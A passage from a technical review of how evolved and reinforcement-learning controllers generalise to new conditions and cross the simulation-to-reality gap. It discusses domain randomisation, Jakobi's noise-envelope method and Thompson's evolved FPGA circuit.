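3. Run the finished agent unchanged for several hundred episodes per grade, along with the untrained network and the reference agent.
4. Repeat this with agents from at least ten replications, and report the average and the spread across replications.

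### Evolved rewards and randomised physics

The second step matters because failures can appear only when conditions are combined, as in an experiment by Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a controller trained only with normal physics to tolerate altered physics. PPO trained the controller on a reward with extra terms, one for each sensor reading and each motor command, and CMA-ES evolved the weights of those terms. They scored each set of weights by running the resulting controller in 25 validation settings that multiplied two physical properties, such as torso mass and floor friction, by factors between 0.1 and 3. PPO never trained in these settings, which provided only a score based on the original reward. An evolved penalty on large motor commands, for example, might lead PPO to a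 gentler gait that also works on a slippery floor.

The comparison method, randomised physics, trained PPO directly in the same 25 settings plus the normal one. A baseline trained with normal physics only. The table gives average scores over five runs in 100 new settings, with factors again between 0.1 and 3:

| Task | Normal physics only | Randomised physics | Evolved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 527 | 907 | 927 |
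| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Both methods had higher averages than the baseline on every task, and each beat the other on two tasks. None of the differences involving the evolved reward was statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, but no result from five runs per method could have met the corrected threshold of p < 0.00625. The smallest p-value a two-sided rank test can give with five runs per method is 2/252 = 0.0079, when every run of one method beats every run of the other. The evolved reward reached that value against the baseline on the pole and the hopper, so its gains on those two tasks are probably real. A sixth run per method would have lowered the smallest possible value to 0.002.

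It is less certain that the evolved reward caused the gains. In every generation, the method trained 60 controllers and passed on the one with the best validation score, so some of the improvement may come from this selection. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the search with the reward left unchanged. The method also used up to 490 million training steps after an initial 30 million, compared with 50 million for randomised physics. It suits cases where controllers can be scored in the varied settings but not trained in them. Where they can be trained in them, randomising the physics is simpler and needs far fewer training steps.

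All the scores in the table come from tests within the range used in evolution. Usaratniwart and colleagues also multiplied the two properties by up to 4.5, on a grid of 15 × 15 combinations. With one multiplier above 3, the controllers with evolved rewards kept high scores on most tasks. With both above 3, performance dropped sharply. If the grid is evenly spaced, 100 combinations lie inside the range, 100 have one property outside it and 25 have both outside. A single average over all combinations outside the range would therefore give those with one property outside four times the weight of those with both, and partly hide the drop.

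### New corridors

Layout is a different kind of change for a robot that evolved in one building. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* describes groups of four simulated wheeled robots that explore a corridor using only cameras. Their controllers evolved in one corridor, under changing light, and then ran unchanged in three others. One came from CMA-ES and one from the cross-entropy method (CEM), which centres each new generation on the average of the best candidates. For comparison, a hand-written controller steered by laser ranging. The table gives the average share of a corridor's sectors that the group visited in 100 episodes:

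| Corridor | Hand-written, laser | CEM, camera | CMA-ES, camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 22 sectors | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| With a corner, 26 sectors | 96% | 83% | 71% |
| With an intersection, 30 sectors | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| With a narrow passage, 33 sectors | 95% | 68% | 40% |

The hand-written controller also did much worse at the intersection, so that corridor is probably hard for any reactive controller. In the corridor with the narrow passage, it lost almost no coverage, while the CEM controller kept 74% of its original coverage and the CMA-ES controller kept 45%. The evolved controllers' losses there could come from evolution in a single layout or from the limits of a camera. Evolving a camera controller in the corridor with the passage would distinguish between these explanations.

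The result also depends on the choice of score. Evolution rewarded mainly forward movement, at five points per step, and the CEM controller earned 131% as much reward in the corridor with the passage as in the original one (6,134 points against 4,673). In the same episodes, its coverage was 74% of that in the original corridor, and coverage is the relevant measure for a robot meant to explore.

The tests also let the robots recover from a collision and carry on, whereas during evolution a collision ended the episode. Without recovery, the CEM controller's result in the original corridor fell from 20.4 sectors to 11.5 and the CMA-ES controller's from 19.4 to 13.6, which put CMA-ES ahead. The experimenters tested the new corridors only with recovery allowed, which favours the CEM controller's tendency to drive forward.

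Each algorithm has only one finished controller, so the 100 episodes measure how reliable that controller is, not whether CEM generally produces better generalists. Suppose the average scores of controllers from separate runs have a standard deviation of 0.10 in a new corridor, and a single controller's score has a standard deviation of 0.30 between episodes. Testing one controller for 100 episodes then gives a standard error of 0.104 for the algorithm's average score, and a million episodes would only reduce it to 0.10. Testing ten controllers for 100 episodes each would reduce it to 0.033.

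### From a flat simulation to a three-dimensional one

In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) moved two robots, A and B, from the two-dimensional simulation where they evolved to a three-dimensional physics engine with friction, inertia and gravity, and kept their network weights the same. The robots had evolved together to find food among obstacles and could signal to each other. The code that connects the networks to the sensors and wheels needed three corrections first. For example, a turn in the old simulation rotated the robot on the spot, but in an early version of the new simulation it also pushed the robot forward, so the robot slid along walls instead of turning away from them.

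Even with the corrections, A reached the food (came within 8 cm of it) in only one of 30 starting configurations, and B in none. Each robot has an input equal to exp(−distance/k), where distance is in metres and k is 1 for A and 1.25 for B, so the input's highest value in a run gives the robot's closest approach. A's closest approach was 8.0 to 8.7 cm in seven other runs, so with a limit of 9 cm it would have succeeded in eight of the 30. B never came closer than about 20 cm, so its failure does not depend on the exact limit.

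Montes-Gonzalez then tested whether B failed because the signals carried too little information. While A was signalling and B was far from the food, B's direction input pointed to A instead of to the food. With this change, B came closer to the food in seven runs, slightly less close in four and exactly as close in 19. B's behaviour therefore still responded to the social input, but B never reached the food. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that B probably cannot navigate well enough under the new physics to use the signals. That is plausible, but the experiment replaced the direction of the food instead of adding to it, so it does not cleanly test whether more information would help. The experiment also did not record when A signalled, and there may have been no signals in some of the 19 unchanged runs.

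These weights did not produce a working team in the new physics. Montes-Gonzalez does not report how the same pair performed in the original simulation, so there is no way to calculate how much of its score the pair kept. The result also comes from one pair, and no pair was evolved in the new simulation to show what is achievable there.

### Unseen terrain and more varied populations

*The Cost of Becoming* (Saad Saoud, 2026) compared three ways of turning a genotype of 34 numbers into the 34 parameters of a walking controller. The direct encoding uses the numbers almost as they are, the static encoding passes them through a fixed formula, and the developmental encoding transforms them over many steps, loosely as an embryo develops. Each encoding had 30 runs of 5,760 evaluations, with matching starting genotypes. Saad Saoud scored every candidate in the same three environments (flat, asymmetric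 and noisy) during evolution, then tested agents in environments that evolution had not used.

The developmental encoding had no reliable advantage over the direct one in the new environments. Saad Saoud gives no scores for those environments, so the size of any difference is unknown. In the three familiar environments, the median final fitness was 1.48 for the developmental encoding and 1.61 for the direct one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.21). The developmental populations were clearly more varied, with a median diversity of 3.08 against 2.03.

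Along with the extra variety, the developmental encoding produced fewer viable offspring after small mutations, 65% compared with 91% for the direct encoding. When a module of the finished controller failed, however, the developmental controllers lost less fitness than the direct ones, 0.36 compared with 0.49 (p = 0.003). The developmental encoding therefore improved tolerance of internal damage but was not shown to improve performance on new terrain.

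### Faster evolution in new environments

Varied offspring are useful when evolution can continue after the change. In much of the literature, transfer means that evolution on one task speeds up later evolution on another. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of transfer in evolutionary algorithms and PPO, with ten trials per condition. In one task, a network had to report whether the number of ones in a string of bits was odd. The string started at two bits and grew by one each time the network achieved a perfect score. CMA-ES and NEAT solved every level, while PPO got no further than the first. But PPO solved the six-bit problem when it started there, so its difficulty was in moving from one level to the next.

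In a maze where a simple round robot had to pass seven markers in order, NEAT reached five on average, CMA-ES about three and PPO one. With a four-legged robot, NEAT also got no further than the first marker. The advantage of evolution depended on a body that was easy to control. All these results were measured after further optimisation, so they don't show how well an agent would perform without it.

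Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found in simulations that populations could reach a goal in fewer generations if the goal changed from time to time. The gain was greatest when each new goal shared subproblems with the previous one, and it grew with the difficulty of the problem. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested adaptation to new goals using evolving logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules. Populations that had evolved under goals combining the same subgoals in different ways adapted rapidly to new combinations of those subgoals, and also to goals in which one subgoal was new.

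A small circuit shows how this works. Suppose that the goal is

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Later the goal becomes

(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w).

Both goals need the same two XOR parts. A circuit built from these parts can switch to the second goal by changing only its final gate, which may take a single mutation, whereas a circuit that reaches the first goal through interconnected, shared gates may need many changes at once. When goals keep switching between such combinations, lineages with separate parts recover faster, so selection favours them.

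Shared structure makes the population easy to re-adapt but does not make any individual circuit robust. AND and OR give the same answer when the two XOR parts agree, which happens for eight of the 16 possible inputs. When the goal switches, the old circuit therefore gets half of the new answers right, which is no better than guessing. A descendant may get all of them right one generation later.

*How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) links generalisation in evolution to learning theory. Past selection can shape development so that random mutations tend to produce useful kinds of variation, much as training shapes a learning system's predictions about new data. Either bias helps only if the new cases share regularities with the old ones. For circuits the regularity might be a reusable XOR part, and for walking robots a pattern of leg movements that suits many surfaces.

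### What predicts success in new conditions

When conditions change, an agent keeps working without further training if its earlier behaviour is still acceptable. Nisioti and colleagues examined this in their 2026 study of task sequences. An evolution strategy scored highest on the next task, before any training on it, in 10 of 14 settings, and in 8 of them it was significantly better than every reinforcement-learning method. No method transferred to an unseen level of a set of physics puzzles in which both the agent's body and the useful behaviour change between levels.

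Their explanation concerns the region of weight space around a solution. They shifted each layer's weights in random directions, by 10% of the layer's overall weight size, and counted how many of the altered networks solved both the current task and the next. Evolution strategies, which favour solutions whose neighbours also work, had the widest such regions. A network in the overlap between two tasks' regions solves both tasks. The size of the overlap correlated with how well a method learned new tasks without forgetting old ones, so it could plausibly predict immediate transfer too, although the reported correlation is not with transfer itself. Some of the 14 settings also alternate between two tasks, so after the first switch the method has already trained on the "next" task. Only the settings with a long sequence of different tasks test new conditions throughout.

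In the other experiments, performance held up best when a test moved one familiar quantity moderately beyond its range in evolution, and worst when it did this to several at once or changed what the agent had to do. Evolution should therefore vary the quantities likely to change in use, and vary them at the same time. When conditions share subproblems, there is good reason to expect agents to re-adapt quickly, but an agent that cannot keep evolving benefits only if it can sense which combination of subproblems it faces.

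This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied only the range used in evolution and then tested the agents on all four grades. That experiment would show directly how much widening the range improves performance at each distance from it. It would need, say, 20 replications at each of four widths, with the same algorithm and budget, plus reference agents evolved in the test conditions. Testing the 80 agents for 500 episodes at each grade would take only 160,000 episodes, or 0.5% of the 32 million that Pagliuca and Nolfi allowed for a single evolutionary run.

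## Moving controllers from simulation to physical machines

For a robot, the physical world is the most important condition outside the range used in evolution. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a physical machine. Researchers still evolve controllers in simulation because evolving on the machine itself is slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites a 1994 experiment in which 100 generations on a real robot took 65 hours, and points out that batteries also run out and machines break.

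Evolving a controller under varied conditions could prepare it for a physical machine if the machine behaves like one more of those conditions. A controller that evolved with friction between 0 and 0.30 should cope with a real track whose friction is 0.12, even if nobody has measured it. But this reasoning holds only if every relevant property of the machine lies within its simulated range. Suppose eight properties matter, and each independently has a 95% chance of lying within its range. The chance that all eight do is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Raising that to 95% would require a chance of about 99.4% for each property. Wider ranges improve these odds but make evolution harder, and they don't help with a property that the simulation leaves out.

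### Noise levels and a real robot

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much random noise a simulation should contain. Their robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that can also measure light. They fitted a mathematical model to measurements of its sensors and wheels, then evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or to approach a lamp. For each task, they did five evolutionary runs without noise, five with the amount they had observed on the real robot, and five with twice that amount. They gave each evolved controller one mark out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and another for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it. The table shows the averages:

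| Task | Noise in simulation | Quality in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| | As observed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| | As observed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Across both tasks, the average mark for how well behaviour in simulation matched behaviour on the real robot was 7.9 with the observed level of noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double the observed level. A rank test on the individual marks gives p ≈ 0.02 for the observed level against each of the others, so the difference is probably real. But the marks are subjective, and a good match does not mean good performance. One lamp-seeking controller scored only 5 for quality but 10 for the match, because it behaved as poorly on the real robot as in simulation.

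Without noise in the simulation, evolution produced controllers that depended on perfect repetition. One turned exactly 90° each time and circled the simulated arena indefinitely. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this route. It then hit obstacles because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

Too much noise in simulation also produced controllers that depended on it. In one lamp-seeking controller, a light sensor on each side drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit, and their readings were too weak to drive it forward. In the simulation, the doubled noise occasionally raised both readings at once, so the robot advanced. The real robot, with less noise, jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the lamp.

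### Jakobi's argument

Jakobi later explained that the doubled noise had failed because it was present in every trial, so controllers could rely on it. The remedy was to change the simulation from trial to trial. The full argument, which Jakobi calls the radical envelope of noise hypothesis, has these steps:

1. A simulation cannot model everything, and it cannot model anything exactly.
2. A controller transfers successfully if it does its task on the real robot. It does not have to move exactly as it did in simulation.
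3. The designer chooses a few interactions between robot and world that are enough for the task, such as how infrared readings depend on the distance to a wall. Jakobi calls these the base set.
4. If the model of the base set were exact, a controller that relied on nothing else would work in reality, because the simulation's other errors would not affect it.
5. The designer varies everything else in the simulation at random between trials. A controller that relies on any of it will do badly in some trials, so selection favours controllers that ignore it.
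6. The designer also varies the base set slightly between trials, by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong. This favours controllers that tolerate its errors.
7. A controller that scores well in every trial should therefore work on the real robot, however crude the simulation is.

The logic is easier to check in symbols. Let m stand for the settings of the modelled interactions and e for everything else, so that agent a scores f(a, m, e). Step 5 aims for a controller whose score does not depend on e:

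f(a, m, e) = g(a, m).

Step 6 aims for a high g(a, m) throughout a range M. If the real robot's values are m\* and e\*, and m\* lies within M, then

f(a, m\*, e\*) = g(a, m\*),

which is high, whatever e\* is.

The conclusion follows, but evolution cannot guarantee the equation in step 5. It tests controllers only on the versions of e that the designer thought to include, and the real e\* may differ from all of them. Jakobi says the hardest part is noticing what needs randomising. For example, suppose a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13 in some situation. A simulation might return a new random value at every step or always return 7, and a controller could rely on either pattern. The designer therefore has to vary the pattern as well as the value.

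A drawback of the method is that controllers may never become reliable if the simulation varies too much, though the impact-of-variation measure can give early warning of this. Jakobi accepts this drawback because a crude simulation makes reliable controllers less likely to evolve, but should not make those that do evolve less likely to transfer.

### A corridor, a triangle and eight legs

Jakobi tested the argument on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the first corridor, and the robot had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation had two straight corridors and no junction. Once the robot had travelled a set distance along the first corridor, the simulation moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. A real maze would have an opening behind the robot at that point, so sensor readings from that stretch of simulated wall varied at random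 between trials. The corridors' width varied between 13 and 23 cm, and the robot's starting angle by up to 22.5° either way. For the modelled part, each trial added a random constant error of up to 1 cm/s to the wheel speeds and changed the range of the infrared sensors. Fitness was the average score over ten trials.

On the real robot, one evolved network made the correct turn in all 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths. One of these widths, 11 cm, was narrower than any in the simulation.

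The other robot hung from a frame above a black-walled arena and moved like a small wheeled vehicle with a camera. It had to approach a white paper triangle and avoid a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Jakobi modelled only the ranges of pixel brightness, which were 0 to 13 for the walls and 14 to 15 for the shapes. The way brightness varied within those ranges changed from trial to trial, and floor and ceiling pixels could take any value. The simulation also randomly shifted the camera's angle and the corners of the shapes, because the real robot's mirror was warped.

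The evolved network used three pixels. It turned the robot on the spot until the triangle came into view and then drove towards it. The robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. Three of the five failures began from the same starting position, where the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, then evolved a controller for a robot with eight legs and 16 motors. A full simulation would have to work out what happens when legs collide or the body drags on the ground, but a robot that walks well does neither. The model was therefore accurate only for good walking. It added up the leg movements on each side, with a greater weight for legs nearer the ground. For example, if two legs near the ground (weight 0.8) move the body forward by 0.1 while two raised legs (weight 0.2) move the other way by 0.1, that side advances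 by

2 × 0.1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12.

Raised legs slowed the simulated robot in a way that they don't slow a real one. But the fastest way to move in the simulation was to lift the legs as high as possible while they swung back for the next step, and a real robot also walks well this way.

| Robot | Generations | Computing time | Same testing on the real robot | Successful real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
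| Khepera in the maze | about 1,000 | 4 hours | 17 months | 60 of 60 |
| Robot with a camera | about 6,000 | 12 hours | 3 years | 195 of 200 |
| Eight-legged robot | about 3,500 | 14 hours | 11 weeks | not reported |

The two sets of trials show that these controllers were reliable, but sixty successes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. The trials also don't show how often controllers from other evolutionary runs would transfer. Jakobi did not test controllers evolved in the same simulations without variation, so the experiments cannot separate the benefit of variation from the benefit of modelling the right things.

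In the closest comparison, an earlier study evolved controllers on the real camera robot for 36 hours. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in constrained lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Variation in the simulation is a plausible reason for Jakobi's better result, but the networks were also different. When Jakobi tried the older type of network in the varied simulation, no reliable controllers evolved.

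The eight-legged robot experiment is evidence only for modelling the right things, since the simulation had no added random variation. Jakobi left it out because the simulated walking already matched the real robot's closely enough. Jakobi states that the evolved controllers walked, turned away from objects and backed off after collisions, but doesn't count the successes or failures.

### What a designer can miss

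Jakobi's recipe depends on the designer recognising what matters. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, found that the readings of real neighbouring light sensors often rose and fell together, which standard simulations had missed because they gave each sensor independent noise. With a lamp two feet away, the readings of two sensors one inch apart had a correlation of 85%, but with the lamp one foot away, the correlation was only 5%.

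This matters to any robot that finds a light by comparing its left and right sensors. If each reading has a random error with standard deviation s, and the two errors have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

s√(2(1 − ρ)).

If each measurement has an error with standard deviation s, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 1.41s when the errors are independent, but only 0.55s when their correlation is 0.85. A simulation with independent noise would therefore make the comparison about 2.6 times noisier than it is on the real robot.

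Meeden evolved controllers to keep a Khepera robot facing a lamp while random turns disturbed it every five steps. One simulation used independent noise for each sensor, and the other used noise that the sensors partly shared. Each had ten evolutionary runs at an overall noise level of 5% and ten at 10%. At 5%, both kinds of controller did much worse on the real robot than in simulation. The drop was larger with independent noise, but not significantly. After further evolution on the real robot, the controllers that started with shared noise averaged 0.795 and the others averaged 0.763 (p < 0.05).

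The significant advantage is therefore in re-adaptation, and the evidence for better immediate transfer is weak. Meeden also kept the type of noise fixed within each evolutionary run, so the experiment does not test Jakobi's full recipe. Drawing a new value of ρ for every trial would force controllers to tolerate all of those values, but a designer who did not know about the correlation would leave ρ at zero, and randomising everything else would not correct the mistake.

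In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton proposes adding random noise to a network's weights every time it is built, as a general substitute for choosing what to vary. A sensor that reads 5% too high has the same effect as raising every weight on that sensor's connections by 5%, so a network that tolerates altered weights should also tolerate some physical errors. Other errors, such as motor commands that arrive late, are less similar to changes in the weights.

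Stanton tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall, with 20 replications per method. Controllers evolved with noisy weights climbed better than those evolved with exact weights. Floor friction was fixed during evolution. When it was made random, the performance of the noisy-weight controllers did not change significantly, while that of the exact-weight controllers fell. With random friction, a test result from a noisy-weight controller beat one from an exact-weight controller about 76% of the time.

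The reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, overstate the certainty. A two-sided rank test on 20 replications against 20 cannot give a value below about 10⁻¹¹, so the tests must have treated results from the same controller as independent. Random friction is also a mild substitute for the differences between a simulation and a physical machine, because it changes one number in the same physics engine. The method is worth testing on a physical robot.

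### Circuits evolved on a chip

Evolution can also take place on the hardware itself. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes evolving circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set the function and wiring of 100 cells. Each circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone, without a clock. Thompson loaded each of the 50 candidates in a generation onto the chip and measured its output for five seconds. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

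Thompson's evolved circuit used only 32 cells, and some of them had no connection that could affect the output. When Thompson fixed these cells at constant values, the circuit worked less well, so they must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A designer listing the interactions that matter would probably have left these out. Later attempts to reproduce the circuit's behaviour in a digital simulation or rebuild it from separate components failed.

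The circuit had no reality gap to cross, but it depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C temperature range that occurred during evolution. At 43.0 °C and 23.5 °C, both outside that range, its output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%, and it did worse on another chip of the same type.

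After the move to another part of the same chip, another circuit in the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The population could re-adapt quickly, although its best circuit was not robust. The result also suggests an easy precaution of rescoring the whole final population on new hardware before choosing a winner.

Thompson planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Because the chips work in parallel, this would not slow evolution down. Thompson and Layzell (2000) took up the idea in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, evolving circuits across temperatures and chips. In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, Silva and Floriano describe their goals as distinguishing the same two tones and making the circuit robust.

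Evolving on several chips carries out Jakobi's step 5 without requiring a list of what to randomise. If a stray interaction is strong on one chip and weak on another, a circuit that depends on it will score badly on at least one. The method doesn't protect against changes in properties that all the chips share, so the chips should differ as much as possible. It is also practical only when copies are cheap. Ten chips cost little, but most laboratories may not be able to afford ten walking robots with different wear and motors.

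### Learning which behaviours transfer

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed a rival method, the transferability approach, which learns during evolution where the simulation is wrong. It uses a function that scores how well a solution should transfer, based on a description of that solution (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013, *Crossing the Reality Gap*). The algorithm runs a few controllers on the real robot, compares the results with the simulation, and uses the comparisons to predict scores for untested controllers. Selection then favours controllers that do well in simulation and are predicted to transfer well.

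Suppose that a robot using gait A walks at 30 cm/s in simulation but at 9 cm/s in reality, because the simulator underestimates how much its feet slip. Using gait B, it walks at 24 cm/s in simulation and 22 cm/s in reality. Evolution then finds gait C, which resembles A and reaches 32 cm/s in simulation, and gait D, which resembles B and reaches 26 cm/s. Selection on simulated speed alone would favor C, but the two real trials suggest that D is the better choice.

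The method resembles Pinville and colleagues' way of estimating generalisation, which also tests a few controllers fully and predicts the results of the rest from similar ones. Here, the full test is a run on the physical robot.

Jakobi's method needs a designer who knows which features of the robot and its environment matter, while the transferability approach needs a physical robot during evolution. Trials on the robot reveal unsuspected errors in the simulation, such as the correlated sensor noise that Meeden found. However, the transferability approach avoids behaviours affected by these errors and doesn't make controllers tolerate them. If every fast gait involves slipping feet, which the simulation models badly, the approach will select a slower gait. Its predictions also apply to one robot on one floor, and may fail once the motors wear or the robot moves to another room. An experimenter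 could combine the two methods by varying the physics in simulation and using the real trials to check for anything the variation missed.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation in reinforcement learning is closely related to Jakobi's recipe. Varying quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength between episodes corresponds to step 6 of Jakobi's argument. Randomising colours and textures in simulated camera images corresponds to step 5, because it stops the agent relying on how the simulator draws surfaces.

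Jakobi's simulations modelled as little as possible and made the rest unreliable, whereas domain randomisation usually starts from a general physics engine and varies its settings. This means the designer doesn't have to invent a model for each task, but the engine needs more computation, and varying its settings cannot correct for an effect that the engine leaves out.

Jakobi's conclusion also applies only to controllers that score well in every trial, which is a stricter standard than most domain randomisation uses, since most reinforcement-learning methods maximise the average score. A physical robot is closer to one fixed draw of the physics than to a new draw in every episode. Suppose that one controller scores 1 in 90% of simulated draws and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.85. The first has the higher average, 0.90, but there is a one in ten chance that it will always fail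 on the laboratory's robot. For a single expensive machine, the second is probably the better choice.

Jakobi warned that reliable controllers might not evolve if the simulated conditions vary too widely. Controllers trained on such wide variation can also become reliable by being too cautious, as the walking humanoids trained on the widest ranges apparently did. Jakobi did not discuss this problem.

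### Evolved controllers on recent hardware

Leung and colleagues' 2025 gecko-like robot is a recent example of an evolved controller on a physical machine. Its walking speeds on hardware, with and without damage, don't show how large its reality gap was without a comparison to its speed in simulation. The controller evolved only with an intact body, so the result also doesn't show what varying the body during evolution would have achieved.

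In some ways, the older studies set a better standard. Meeden compared ten controllers from each kind of simulation on a real robot, and Jakobi and colleagues compared five from each noise level on each task. Such comparisons can show whether a change to the simulation improves transfer, which a successful demonstration with a single robot cannot.

A direct test of variation would evolve ten controllers with variation and ten without, using the same simulator, network and budget. Running each controller for 20 real trials of 30 seconds would take 400 trials, or a little over three hours of robot time. Running the same controllers in the simulator would show what share of its simulated performance each one kept on the robot. The test would also need a second floor surface or a second robot, because a controller evolved without variation might happen to suit the first floor or robot.
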